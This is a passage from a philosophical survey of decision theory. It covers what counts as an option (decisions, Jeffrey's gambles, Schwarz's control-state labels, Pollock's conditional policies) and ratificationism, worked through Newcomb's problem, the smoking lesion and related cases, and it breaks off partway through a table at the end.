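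Even there, Bales's argument depends heavily on Lil's habits. Among the 990,101 people who intend to refrain, only 200 are androids. Once Lil intends to refrain, her credence that she is an android should therefore fall to about 0.0002. If she reconsidered with that credence, CDT would value pressing at about 4.98 and recommend it. Only Stakes prevents her from reconsidering. Bales considers it an advantage that his account requires Lil to refrain, since similar proposals by Joyce and Frank Arntzenius allow either choice. But someone who agrees that options are intentions and rejects Stakes could be left without a stable recommendation.

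EDT can run into similar trouble if the agent treats her inclinations as evidence before she acts. *Egan and Agents* describes how Paul might notice that he is inclined to refrain, conclude that he is probably no psychopath and start to favour pressing. That inclination would suggest that he is a psychopath after all, so he would favour refraining again. This wavering does not arise in the calculation above, which assumes that Lil does not yet know which way she is inclined.

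### Koon's objections

Koon argues that decisions do not meet Hedden's conditions either, because the outside world can limit what an agent is able to decide. In the standard examples, which come from Harry Frankfurt, a demon monitors an agent's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a certain decision. She cannot make that decision, but someone with the same beliefs and desires and no demon can.

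Hedden originally replied that a person in this situation cannot properly exercise her rational capacities, so there is nothing she rationally ought to do. Koon responds with the example of someone who can invest her savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop her from deciding to jump but doesn't care about her finances. She buys the tickets, and the angel never intervenes. It still seems fair to criticise her for not investing the money.

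In 2015 Hedden limited his reply to cases where the demon would block the decision that looks best to the agent. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who would block the decision to invest. Even then, jumping into the woodchipper would be less rational than buying lottery tickets, so some rational requirements must still apply to the agent.

Koon also has a more general argument against combining ability with supervenience. For any agent, there could be another person in the same mental state who is about to be killed by lightning. Making a decision takes time, so this duplicate cannot make one before she dies. The ability condition then implies that she has no options, and supervenience implies that the first agent has none either, even if the first agent is safe. Since this argument applies to everyone at every moment, the two conditions together imply that no one ever has any options.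 Koon keeps the ability condition, because without it a person might be required to do something impossible, such as cure cancer last Tuesday, and gives up supervenience.

According to Koon, Hedden really wants options to be transparent, meaning that an agent should believe she has an option if and only if she has it. But what she can do depends partly on what is about to happen to her, and she cannot be infallible about that. This is true of decisions as well as bodily movements.

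Hedden could weaken the ability condition. In one sense, someone can play the piano even when there is no piano in the room. In a similar sense, the duplicate is able to decide even though the lightning will prevent her from doing so. Both people would then have the same options. But an agent might then have an option that she cannot take on this occasion, which the ability condition should exclude.

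He could also give up perfect transparency and argue that people are wrong less often about what they can decide than about what they can do. Koon replies that this is true of fording a creek but not of simple bodily movements, about which we may be wrong even less often than about decisions. Koon's own options, which combine bodily and mental movements over a short interval, deal with two of Hedden's examples. Oversleeping and deciding to stay in bed involve different mental movements, and writing an article next month is not part of what the academic can do now.

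Koon maintains that supervenience is Hedden's only reason for restricting options to decisions. But Hedden also argues, independently of supervenience, that an agent should allow for failed attempts. This argument still counts against Koon's options when an agent might be paralysed, as in the example of raising one's arms. The decision is the better option here, although it can raise a smaller version of the same difficulty. If the agent thinks a demon may prevent her from deciding, then "I decide" includes the news that no demon has done so.

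*Options as mentalia*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, defends mental options on psychological grounds, defining options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that an agent takes to be feasible for herself. Someone choosing a restaurant chooses only from those she knows about, and a painter may choose to paint something she has only imagined. On this definition, an overconfident Twin Jane has the option of fording the creek, so Hedden's ability condition fails. The definition also leaves open what EDT should condition on, because Jane represents crossing the creek to herself and could calculate its news value by conditioning either on crossing or on deciding to cross.

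## The option as a control state, a gamble or a conditional policy

Jane can put her decision to ford the creek into words. Jeffrey, Schwarz and Pollock have each proposed options that are neither ordinary acts nor decisions like hers. Jeffrey's agent chooses a set of probabilities for what she will do. Schwarz's agent chooses a proposition that stands for an internal state without describing it, and Pollock's adopts a policy of trying to do something if she can.

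### The marksman and the limits of description

Someone who decides to raise her arm normally knows without looking that it will go up. Anscombe called this "knowledge without observation", though her own claim was slightly different and concerned what people know about the intentional acts they are performing. This idea is one source of the condition that Schwarz calls Deliberational Certainty, which says that a proposition is one of an agent's options only if deciding could make her certain of it. Another source is Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation as a process that ends with the agent certain of the option she has picked.

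The condition suits EDT because P(O | A) is how strongly an agent would expect O if she learned A. Without the condition, A could be something she would not learn by deciding.

But certainty is rare, because an agent's evidence seldom rules out every way in which a description of her option could be false. Schwarz calls this the evidence problem, and he asks whether it would be rational to bet one's life on any informative proposition about one's own act. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* adds that people are sometimes uncertain which acts are available to them.

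Jeffrey's marksman raises a different difficulty, the cover problem. He can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, so he needs thousands of options, but he has no words to tell them apart. Schwarz rejects the reply that the marksman chooses only to aim at the target and his body does the rest. He argues that the marksman points the rifle one way and not another because of what he wants and what he knows about the wind. The marksman therefore controls much more than whether he aims, though Schwarz does not claim that every detail of the posture is voluntary.

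Schwarz's third difficulty, the ability problem, comes from the requirement that an agent be able to make her options true. Whether she can depends partly on facts outside her mind, which she may be wrong about.

All three difficulties return if the option is "I decide to do A". "I decide to shoot at the target" is true of the marksman whichever of thousands of postures he adopts. "I decide to set my joints at exactly these angles" is specific enough, but he does not know the angles. Suppose someone offers him a prize for deciding on one exact setting. If that decision, described in this way, were among his options, it would certainly win the prize and he would be irrational to miss it, even though he has no idea which of his possible decisions it is.

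The evidence problem arises even for a hiker who only has to turn left or right. She might be unsure exactly what she has decided, whether she has really decided, or whether she has the willpower to decide. A demon or exhaustion might also leave her unable to decide.

### Jeffrey's gambles

Jeffrey had met a similar problem in the theory of learning. A glance at a cloudy sky doesn't make a person certain that it is cloudy, and she can't put into words everything she saw that affected her opinion. Yet on the standard account, she learns by becoming certain of some proposition and conditioning on it. Jeffrey therefore let experience change her probabilities without making anything certain. If the glance raises her probability for cloud to 0.9, and her probability for rain is 0.5 given cloud and 0.1 otherwise, her new probability for rain is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

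In 1965 and again in 1968, Jeffrey proposed to treat choice in the same way. According to Schwarz, philosophers have largely forgotten this proposal, though they still use the account of learning. On this proposal, an option is an assignment of probabilities x₁, ..., xₙ to propositions X₁, ..., Xₙ, exactly one of which will be true. The walker at the shrub might choose a 0.49 probability of eating a blueberry, a 0.49 probability of eating a tutsan berry and a 0.02 probability that something stops her from eating either. She needn't be certain of any of these outcomes, which answers the evidence problem.

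Such an assignment is not a proposition, so EDT cannot condition on it. The natural substitute is to average the news values, x₁V(X₁) + ... + xₙV(Xₙ). This average can give the wrong answer if the list of propositions is incomplete. In case two of the smoking lesion, where the lesion overrides some choices to abstain, an agent who chooses to smoke is certain to smoke. If she chooses to abstain, she has a 0.12 probability of smoking and 0.88 of abstaining. With the earlier news values of −18.6 for smoking and −9.1 for abstaining, the average is −18.6 for choosing to smoke and about −10.2 for choosing to abstain, so by this method she should choose to abstain.

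Conditioning on the choice reversed the ranking, with −10 for choosing to smoke and −18.8 for choosing to abstain. The averages are wrong because they assume her choice is evidence about the lesion only through what she ends up doing. A person who smokes because she chose to is less likely to have the lesion than the average smoker, since some smokers smoke against their choice. The list therefore has to include both whether she has the lesion and whether she smokes.

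Schwarz's main objection concerns where the probabilities in an option come from. He imagines a robot whose program sends a signal that normally moves it left. The robot assigns probability 0.2 to a glass wall or slippery floor preventing the movement. On Jeffrey's account, it has the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, it may have only a 50–50 option. Something in the robot has to work out which gamble goes with which signal, and revise this when it gets new information.

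An engineer could write a rule into the program. Suppose a wall always stops the robot and a slippery floor stops it half the time. The probability of moving left would then be

P(no wall and not slippery) + 0.5 × P(no wall and slippery).

This works for walls and slippery floors. But the robot could not use the rule to discover that a strong wind also matters, or that its new tyres grip better than the old ones.

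### A proposition for each control state

Schwarz's solution starts from the signal that steers an agent's behaviour. In any agent, beliefs and desires lead to such an internal state, which he calls a control state. It may start a movement, shift attention or set up a commitment for later. The agent need not be conscious of this state or able to say what it has decided to do.

For each control state X, Schwarz adds a new proposition X* to those the agent already assigns probabilities to. These new propositions are the agent's options. When she chooses X*, she becomes certain of it and X occurs. X* works as a label, and only a reliable mechanism connects it with X. It does not mean that her arm rises, that she decides to raise it, or that a particular signal leaves her brain.

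Because X* describes nothing, it is logically compatible with any ordinary proposition about the world. The marksman can have thousands of such labels, which deals with the cover problem. He can also be certain of the one he chooses without being certain of anything about his arms or rifle, which deals with the evidence problem.

The labels must still make some outcomes more probable than others, or the agent would have no reason to prefer one label to another. Suppose the robot has sent the command for moving left 100 times. On a dry floor it moved left in all 60 attempts, and on a slippery floor in 20 out of 40. The robot can use these frequencies as its probabilities, so no engineer has to supply them. If it does not know the state of the floor, P(moves left | X*) is 0.8. If it finds out that the floor is slippery, the probability falls to 0.5.

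EDT now conditions on X*:

V(X*) = Σ P(O | X*) × U(O).

Suppose moving left is worth 10 to the robot and straining its motor on the spot is worth −5. A second command, Y*, reliably moves it right, which is worth 5. Then V(X*) is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, so the robot should choose X*. On a floor it knows to be slippery, V(X*) is 2.5, so it should choose Y*. If it conditioned on moving left, the value would be 10 on either floor, and it would always choose to go left.

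The robot's choice of X* thus amounts to one of Jeffrey's gambles if its movement screens off X* from everything else it cares about, meaning that once it knows whether it has moved, learning X* would not change any other relevant probability. When this condition fails, as in the second lesion case, the robot can still use P(O | X*) directly.

Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, suggests that designers could have a robot acquire these associations by choosing commands at random early in its life and recording what happens. Engineers build robots that predict the results of their own commands. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is growing evidence that similar mechanisms contribute to human motor control. This makes it plausible that people learn what their motor commands do, though it doesn't show that they deliberate about labels like X*.

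The ability problem is harder to remove. Even though an agent's probabilities include a label for the control state of choosing to turn left, Frankfurt's demon could still strike her down before she made that choice. Schwarz responds by restricting decision theory to agents who can realise every control state on their list. He admits that this may also exclude an agent who merely suspects that there is a demon. Her suspicion seems to be a reason against turning left, but the probability of being struck down given that she chooses to turn left is zero, because the demon would have struck before she could choose.

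### Pollock's conditional policies

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, is mainly concerned with agents who suspect that they may be unable to act. He begins with a choice between going to a movie and reading at home. He can reach the cinema only by bus, and he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the drivers are on strike. The possible strike does not affect the expected value of going to the movie, because anyone who goes to the movie has managed to get there. Pollock calls the assumption that people can always do what they choose "action omnipotence".

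He considers replacing acts with decisions but rejects the idea, because deciding can have consequences that he thinks are irrelevant to the act. In his example, deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife and make him feel guilty, although she would be excited once he was running. The example isn't very persuasive. If he will run only after deciding to, he can't get her excitement without first facing her anger, so the anger should count.

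Tryings work better as options. Suppose you can have $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed now but may recover. Trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 times the chance of success, so it is the better choice if that chance is above one in ten.

But Pollock denies that people can always try. If he throws a wooden block into an incinerator and then asks you to paint it red, he thinks nothing you could do would count as trying. He attributes this to your beliefs, since you still couldn't try if he had only fooled you into thinking the block was gone. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, argue that a person can try to do what she believes to be impossible, and that whoever tries to try succeeds in trying. If they are right, the block is not a counterexample. Pollock's further point is harder to answer: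 a decision always comes before the act, so an agent who loses consciousness in between will not try anything.

Pollock therefore wants to allow for two uncertainties, whether the agent will be able to try and whether she will succeed if she does. He first multiplies the value of trying by the probability of being able to try, but an example shows that this is wrong. Suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. Act A would add another $10, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that you will be able to try it. Act B would add $1 for certain. Multiplying gives 0.5 × $20 = $10 for A and $11 for B, although A is clearly better. The calculation for A wrongly halves the $10 that you would get anyway.

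His corrected formula counts only what the attempt adds:

EU(A) = P(can try A) × [V(try A) − V(nil | can try A)].

Here nil means trying none of the alternatives. A now gets 0.5 × ($20 − $10) = $5 and B gets $1.

The condition "can try A" in the last term matters for EDT. Suppose you have no money except a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 note in a lottery. Rotating the note in your hand is pointless, but you can do it only if you have won. So the news value of trying to rotate the note is $20, while the news value of not trying is almost zero. Pollock's formula compares trying with not trying on the assumption that you have the note, so the difference is zero.

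He then proves that ranking acts by this formula is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing". The value of such a policy is

P(can try A) × V(try A) + P(cannot) × V(nil | cannot).

In the example with the guaranteed $10, this is 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15 for A and $11 for B. In this sense, Pollock's agent chooses between conditional policies when she seems to be choosing between acts.

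Pollock's probabilities for being able or unable to try do not depend on which policy the agent adopts, so adopting a policy is never good news about her abilities. Suppose that in the arm-raising example the remote danger, which has a probability of 0.001, is a demon who stops the agent from even trying. The news values are still −1 for trying and about −20 for not trying, so under simple EDT she should try. Pollock's formula gives 0.999 × (−1 − 0), or about −1, so under his theory she should keep her arms down.

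But the formula gives the wrong answer when a demon punishes the agent for being about to act. Suppose turning left is worth 10, turning right 8, doing nothing 0 and death −10,000. There is a 1 per cent chance of a demon who will kill the agent if she is about to turn left. Under Pollock's policy for turning left, she does nothing if she cannot try, and the demon does not kill people for doing nothing, so that case is worth 0. Turning left therefore gets 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and beats turning right, although the risk of death should lower its value by about 100.

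Conditional policies don't help the marksman either, since "try to hit the target if you can" covers all his postures. They also don't resolve the dispute about hidden causes, which Pollock regards as a separate matter. If everyone is able to smoke, his formula with EDT's probabilities still takes into account what smoking indicates about the lesion.

### What a label can be evidence for

Schwarz's model handles the marksman case, but the options in it have no evidential bearing of their own. If the option is "she smokes", an agent can look up how many smokers get cancer. There are no such figures for people in her control state, X*, and she couldn't recognise X* in a medical survey even if there were. She has to connect X* with the world through her own experience or through a theory of how her body and mind work.

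This is a small drawback for simple movements, because people make them constantly and see the results at once. But a person may decide to marry or to move to Paris only once in her life, and she learns how it turned out only years later. For decisions like these, Schwarz keeps to ordinary descriptions of acts and decisions. Advice to other people also has to use such descriptions, because telling someone to choose X* would mean nothing to her.

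In Newcomb's problem, EDT's recommendation depends on whether X* can be evidence of what a predictor did earlier. One proposal would rule this out by treating options as interventions, acts that the agent performs by means independent of the other causes in the situation. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that causal decision theory follows if the agent conditions on interventions. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, a short piece from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, finds the idea compelling largely because it promises a way of understanding the dispute over Newcomb's problem. The two sides would disagree about the status of a common-sense view of what genuine choice requires, not about whether people should sometimes pass up the option they expect to leave them best off.

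Control states are not generally interventions in this sense. They result from an agent's beliefs and desires, so a predictor who knows those well enough can foresee them. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz describes a predictor who makes mistakes only because it has imperfect access to the causes of the choice, which fix the choice completely. The choice then has no uncaused part, but the agent still has a decision to make, as robots do. In *IDT again*, he adds that the agent in Newcomb's problem should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides.

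A robot could even learn the correlation by trial and error. Let X* be its label for the command that makes it take one box, and Y* the command that makes it take both. In 200 practice rounds, a random device picks each command 100 times. The predictor cannot foresee what the device will do and fills the opaque box half the time, so the robot finds the million in 50 of the 100 rounds with each command. The news value is $500,000 for X* and $501,000 for Y*.

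The robot now starts to choose by news value, and the predictor, who knows its program, foresees that it will take both boxes. The robot finds the opaque box empty. Its frequency for the million given Y* drops to 50 in 101, and the news value of Y* drops to about $496,000, so next time it chooses X*. If the predictor foresees this too, the box is full, the news value of X* rises, and the robot keeps taking one box.

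A causalist would object that the practice rounds were the better evidence, because the random device worked like a randomised medical trial and showed what the commands cause. The evidentialist can reply that the robot's next choice will not be random, so the later rounds resemble it more closely.

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz suggests that it might be best to design the robot so that its database contains nothing about where its commands come from, because he doesn't want it to reason backward from a choice to the past. His example is Jack, who would hire a limousine for £2,000 only if he were immensely rich. Jack clearly should not hire one just because doing so would be evidence that he is rich. EDT agrees if Jack has already seen his bank balance. Newcomb's problem is harder because the agent has not seen inside the box.

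The robot in the example takes one box even though it stores no information about causes, only counts of what accompanied each command. To stop this, its designers would have to prevent it from connecting commands with earlier events at all. The probability of the million would then be the same given X* as given Y*, and EDT would favour taking both boxes by $1,000. That result would come from the restriction on what the robot may learn, because X* can be correlated with the prediction even if it describes nothing. Schwarz's reason for the restriction is that the robot cannot influence the past. Evidentialists agree that it cannot, but deny that this makes the correlation irrelevant.

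Most human agents in Newcomb's problem have no practice rounds. They know only which boxes other people took and how those people fared. An agent might reason that X* will lead her to take one box, that 95 per cent of those who take one box find the million, and that her own chance given X* is therefore 95 per cent. In case two of the lesion, the same reasoning would lead an agent who chooses to smoke to apply the figures for smokers and put the probability of the lesion at 0.286, when the correct figure is 0.2. The agent in Newcomb's problem can rely on the records only if she has reason to think that the predictor's success extends to control states like hers.

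## Jeffrey's separation of choice from performance

Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the option with the highest news value is not always the one to choose. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he tried to correct his theory without adding causal notions. His proposal uses both the decision and the act in a single calculation. The agent supposes that she has finally decided on an option, takes account of what this decision indicates about the world, and then compares the acts she might perform.

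An option is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent supposing she has finally decided on it. Ratificationism is the doctrine that agents should choose ratifiable options. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's "romantic" version of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

### Supposing a decision and comparing acts

Write D(A) for the final decision to do A. The news value of an act B, given that decision, is

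V(B | D(A)) = Σ P(O | B & D(A)) × U(O).

An act A is ratifiable if V(A | D(A)) is at least as high as V(B | D(A)) for every alternative B. This definition is essentially Sobel's, since Jeffrey gave only an informal one.

The formula requires the agent to consider doing B after deciding on A. Her probability for this must be above zero, so she cannot apply the test if she is certain that she would do whatever she decided. She has to allow for slips between decision and act. Jeffrey's examples of what might cause a slip include a stroke that prevents a prisoner from confessing as he had decided to, and a secret dose of a truth drug that makes him confess against his decision. A change of mind does not count as a slip, because the agent is supposing a final decision.

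In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the agent's decision 99 per cent of the time. If she has decided on one box, the opaque box contains the million with probability 0.99. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both, through some slip, is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. If she has decided on both boxes, the probability of the million is 0.01, so taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

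| | V of taking one box | V of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Given a decision for one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Given a decision for both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent who had decided on one box would therefore wish to take both, while an agent who had decided on both would be content with her decision, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

Jeffrey's rule compares figures only within a row, whereas an evidentialist who treats decisions as options compares the rows with each other. If one decision in a thousand miscarries at random, deciding on one box has a news value of about $990,001 and deciding on both about $10,999, so she decides on one box. Jeffrey's rule gives the opposite advice, although it also conditions on the decision, because it uses the decision only to set the agent's beliefs about what the boxes contain and then evaluates the performance alone.

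Jeffrey used a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each gets −4, and if both stay silent, each gets −1. If only one confesses, he gets 0 and the other gets −10. Each thinks the other will almost certainly choose as he does, so staying silent has a news value of about −1 and confessing about −4. But given a decision to confess, confessing is worth about −4 and staying silent about −10. Given a decision to stay silent, confessing is worth about 0 and staying silent about −1. Confessing is the only ratifiable option because it is worth more than staying silent whichever decision is given.

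The rule also gives the causalist's answer in case one of the smoking lesion, where the lesion acts on the choice. Suppose there are a few random slips. Half of those who decide to smoke have the lesion, so after that decision smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50. Among those who decide to abstain, about 6 per cent have the lesion, so smoking is worth about 4.1 and abstaining about −5.9. The agent should smoke, and she can reach this answer without noticing any earlier urge.

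### What the performance may reveal

These results depend on the assumption that the decision screens off the performance, so that, given the decision, the performance is no evidence about the prediction, the other prisoner or the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, this is reasonable if the predictor has studied the agent's mind and her slips in carrying out the decision are accidents.

Suppose instead that the predictor foresees which boxes she will actually take, including any slip, and is right 99 per cent of the time whatever she has decided. Given either decision, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so one-boxing is the only ratifiable option. One-boxing would be ratifiable even if the connection between act and prediction were much weaker, as long as, given a decision for one box, taking one box instead of both raised the probability of the million by at least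 0.001.

According to Sobel, Jeffrey defended ratificationism in 1981 but had given it up by the time he finished the second edition. He changed his mind because of a prisoner's dilemma from Bas van Fraassen in which the two prisoners' slips are correlated. In his preface, Jeffrey claims that the rule gives the right solution in many of the troublesome cases but adds "alas! not all", which Sobel takes to be a last-minute insertion. In *Decision*, his later restatement of the theory, Jeffrey agrees that the rule failed in certain cases. He recast it several years later, and eventually denied that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all.

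Case two of the smoking lesion, where the lesion overrides some choices to abstain, has the same feature. Of the 500 people who choose to abstain, 60 smoke anyway, and all of them have the lesion. Only 40 of the 440 who do abstain have it. Given a choice to abstain, smoking is therefore worth −100 + 10 = −90 and abstaining about −9.1, so abstaining is ratifiable. If a few of those who choose to smoke fail to do so by accident, smoking is worth −10 and abstaining −20 given that choice. Smoking is then ratifiable too, so the rule does not determine which to choose.

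Sobel thinks an everyday case about a filmgoer is more damaging to ratificationism than van Fraassen's prisoners. The filmgoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for her to notice, if and only if there is popcorn, and that she will go to the lobby only if this signal influences her. Suppose finding popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10, missing available popcorn −2, and staying when there is none 0. Her probability for popcorn is 0.01, so staying is sensible.

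If she had decided to go, she would think it 99 per cent likely that there was popcorn. Only an accident, such as a stroke, would then keep her in her seat, and an accident is no evidence about popcorn. Going is worth 9.8 and staying −1.98, so going is ratifiable. If she had decided to stay but found herself walking to the lobby anyway, she would suspect that the signal had overcome her decision. The probability of popcorn is then 0.99 if she goes and 0.01 if she stays, so going is worth 9.8 and staying −0.02. Staying is therefore not ratifiable, and by Jeffrey's rule she should go to the lobby, even though there is almost certainly no popcorn there.

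A defender might ask whether someone who walks to the lobby after finally deciding not to has changed her mind rather than slipped. Sobel replies that she could go intentionally, knowing what she was doing, without having made a new decision. His objection therefore works only if some intentional acts don't result from a decision. Someone who holds that they all do could dispute his description of the case, though the signal might still act on the walker's legs directly, as the lesion does in case two.

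### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines the notion without a separate decision. His agent conditions on the act and then holds fixed the states of the world that she cannot influence, such as the contents of the opaque box. Write K for these states. The utility of B on the supposition that she does A is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(B & K),

and A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. The agent uses A to estimate how likely each state is, then looks up what B would yield in each of them. Since U(A | A) is simply V(A), the definition compares the news value of A with the causal expected utility of its rivals, calculated from the probabilities she would have if she did A.

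This definition does not require the possibility of a slip between choice and performance. If the agent takes only one box, she does not take both, so the news value of taking both is undefined on that supposition. But the million still has a probability on that supposition, so she can value taking both by adding $1,000 to whatever the opaque box contains. Skyrms therefore uses U for the rivals, and says that replacing it with V would produce nonsense. Jeffrey's version avoids the same difficulty by conditioning on a decision, which is compatible with more than one act.

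The two definitions agree about Newcomb's problem when the predictor foresees decisions and slips are rare, but disagree when it foresees movements. Supposing that the agent takes one box, Skyrms's definition gives $990,000 for that act and $991,000 for taking both. Supposing that she takes both, it gives $10,000 for taking one and $11,000 for taking both. Two-boxing is again the only ratifiable option, because she uses the movement as evidence for the prediction only once, when she estimates the probability of the million. In Jeffrey's version, she may revise that probability again for each act she compares.

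More generally, if one act is better than every other act in every state, it is the only ratifiable act under Skyrms's definition. Smoking is better by 10 with the lesion and without it, so it is the only ratifiable act in both cases. The popcorn problem has no such act. If we suppose the filmgoer goes, going is worth 9.8 and staying is worth −1.98. If we suppose she stays, staying is worth −0.02 and going is worth −9.8. Both options are therefore ratifiable.

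| Problem | Ratifiable under Jeffrey's version | Ratifiable under Skyrms's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, decision foreseen | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Newcomb, movement foreseen | One box | Both boxes |
| Lesion, case one | Smoking | Smoking |
| Lesion, case two | Smoking and abstaining | Smoking |
| Popcorn | Going | Going and staying |

Skyrms's definition no longer rules out the sensible option in the popcorn problem, but the filmgoer still needs a way to choose between staying and going. Schwarz (2014), in *Back to ratificationism?*, mentions two possible rules. Under the first, she picks the ratifiable option with the highest causal expected utility by her present probabilities, which is staying. Under the second, she picks the ratifiable option with the highest utility on the supposition that she chooses it, which is going.

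Skyrms's definition relies on a causal distinction between acts and states. Suppose the student deciding whether to study for an exam wrongly treats passing and failing as states that her act cannot influence. Not studying has a value of 5 if she passes and −2 if she fails. On the supposition that she studies, her chance of passing is 0.9, so studying is worth 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 4.3. On the supposition that she does not study, her chance of passing is 0.2, so studying is worth −6.2 and not studying is worth −0.6. Not studying is better on both suppositions, so it is the only ratifiable option, which is plainly bad advice. To avoid the mistake, she has to know that studying affects her result.

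Under Jeffrey's version she needs no such classification. If her chance of passing depends only on whether she studies, studying is worth 0.1 and not studying −0.6 after either decision, so she should study. Sobel considers Jeffrey's revision relatively conservative for this reason. Its only new basic notion is a decision distinct from and prior to an action. The popcorn problem shows the drawback of leaving causes out, since the probabilities alone do not distinguish a trip that leads to popcorn from one that merely indicates it.

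Skyrms concludes that ratifiability is not an effective way to rescue EDT. An agent who can already tell which states are beyond her influence can calculate causal expected utility directly and does not need a ratifiability test. He thinks even the original theory requires some causal judgement, because somebody has to identify which propositions the agent can make true. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) notes that others have argued that ratification failed to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory, and extends Huttegger's more recent attempt to reconcile them through a model of deliberation.

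Skyrms proves that if an agent's deliberation ends with her certain that she will do A, then under two conditions A has the highest causal expected utility at that moment. A must have been ratifiable throughout the last stretch before she became certain, and her probabilities for the states given each act must have changed smoothly. Once she gives A a probability of 1, conditioning on A makes no difference, so U(B | A) equals U(B) for every B. If some B were better than A at that moment, it would also have been better on the supposition of A shortly before, and A would not have been ratifiable.

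### Problems without a ratifiable option

Skyrms's Mean Demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will perform and arranged the world to make her suffer for that act. She is certain the prediction is correct.

| | Demon predicted Act 1 | Demon predicted Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

Supposing she performs Act 1, that act is worth −50 and Act 2 is worth 0. Supposing she performs Act 2, it is worth −100 and Act 1 is worth 0. Whichever she picks, she would prefer the other. Jeffrey's version gives the same result if the demon foresees her decision and her slips are random.

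Both of the simpler theories recommend an act. EDT favours Act 1, which has a news value of −50, over Act 2, which has a news value of −100. If x is the agent's probability that the demon predicted Act 1, causal decision theory values Act 1 at −50x and Act 2 at −100(1 − x), so it recommends Act 1 if x is below two-thirds and Act 2 if x is above two-thirds.

Skyrms proves that if the agent knows that she will maximise causal expected utility given whatever she learns, and knows how she will break ties, then she must already be sure of choosing a ratifiable act. This example has no ratifiable act, so she cannot know both. If she knows that she will maximise but not how she will break ties, x must be exactly two-thirds, where the acts are equally good.

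She might use a device that selects Act 1 two-thirds of the time. If the demon's forecast follows the same odds, each act is worth about −33.3 and she has no reason to regret using the device. In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) proves that some option is always ratifiable, given finitely many acts and states, if randomising meets two conditions. It must carry no penalty, and a random mixture of acts must provide no evidence about the states beyond what the acts in it provide. The proof closely follows the proof that games have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

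Either condition can fail. Halpern describes a predictor that puts $1,000 in either a red box or a blue box, whichever the agent will not choose. Tossing a fair coin to decide is ratifiable here. But suppose the predictor also puts the money in the red box whenever it foresees that she will randomise. If she decides to toss the coin, she then has strong evidence that the money is in the red box and would rather take that box. If she decides to take either box, she would prefer the other, so nothing is ratifiable. Charging her to use the coin can have the same effect.

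William Harper, who defends ratifiability as a requirement on rational choice, calls such problems "genuinely pathological" and accepts that the theory makes no recommendation in them. Halpern disagrees, because randomising takes some mental effort and a small penalty for it is hardly pathological. He would follow causal decision theory and accept any regret. Skyrms allows that an agent who finds that no option is ratifiable may as well take the one with the highest current expected utility. These replies make ratifiability optional in exactly the cases where the agent's choice changes her view of which option is best.

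### Should an agent reject an unratifiable option?

A problem from Ellery Eells and Harper has one ratifiable option, but causal decision theory may recommend a different one. Armendt (1988) reports the case in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* and sides with the causal theory. The agent can choose A, B or C, and a very accurate predictor has forecast whether she will choose C.

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
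|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If p is her probability that the predictor forecast C, the causal values are 1 + 4p for A, 3 − p for B and 2 + 2p for C. She should choose B if p is below one-third, C if p is between one-third and one-half, and A if p is above one-half. But if she supposes that she chooses A, she becomes nearly sure that the forecast was "not C", and B looks better, while if she supposes that she chooses C, A looks better. B is the only option that still looks best when she supposes that she chooses it.

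Plain EDT does not choose B either. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the news values are 1.04 for A, 2.99 for B and 3.98 for C, so EDT recommends C. It does so even when p is 0.6, where causal decision theory recommends A.

Eells and Harper think B is the correct answer at every value of p. Armendt thinks an agent should clearly choose A or C if her initial probabilities favour it. She might observe her own deliberation, change her probabilities and settle on B. Armendt replies that causal decision theory lets her use any information she obtains before she chooses, but he sees no reason to think that every plausible way of learning from deliberation would lead to B. He also rejects the claim that correct choices are ratifiable whenever a ratifiable choice is available, because ratifiability means that an agent would remain happy with her choice, which is pleasant but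 is not what makes a choice correct.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the time between decision and performance. Suppose p is 0.6 and the agent settles on A, which she values at 3.4. If she then reflects on what she has decided, p falls to about 0.01, so A is worth 1.04 and B is worth 2.99. If she can still change her mind, even causal decision theory now recommends B. Armendt and his opponents therefore give different advice mainly to an agent who does not notice what her decision indicates, or notices too late to change it.

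Ratificationism has more trouble when the only ratifiable option is obviously poor, a kind of problem Skyrms pointed out in 1984. In Schwarz's version, the agent may open a black box, a white box or neither, and a nearly perfect predictor has filled the boxes as follows.

| | Foresaw black | Foresaw white | Foresaw neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open black | $2 | $1,000 | $0 |
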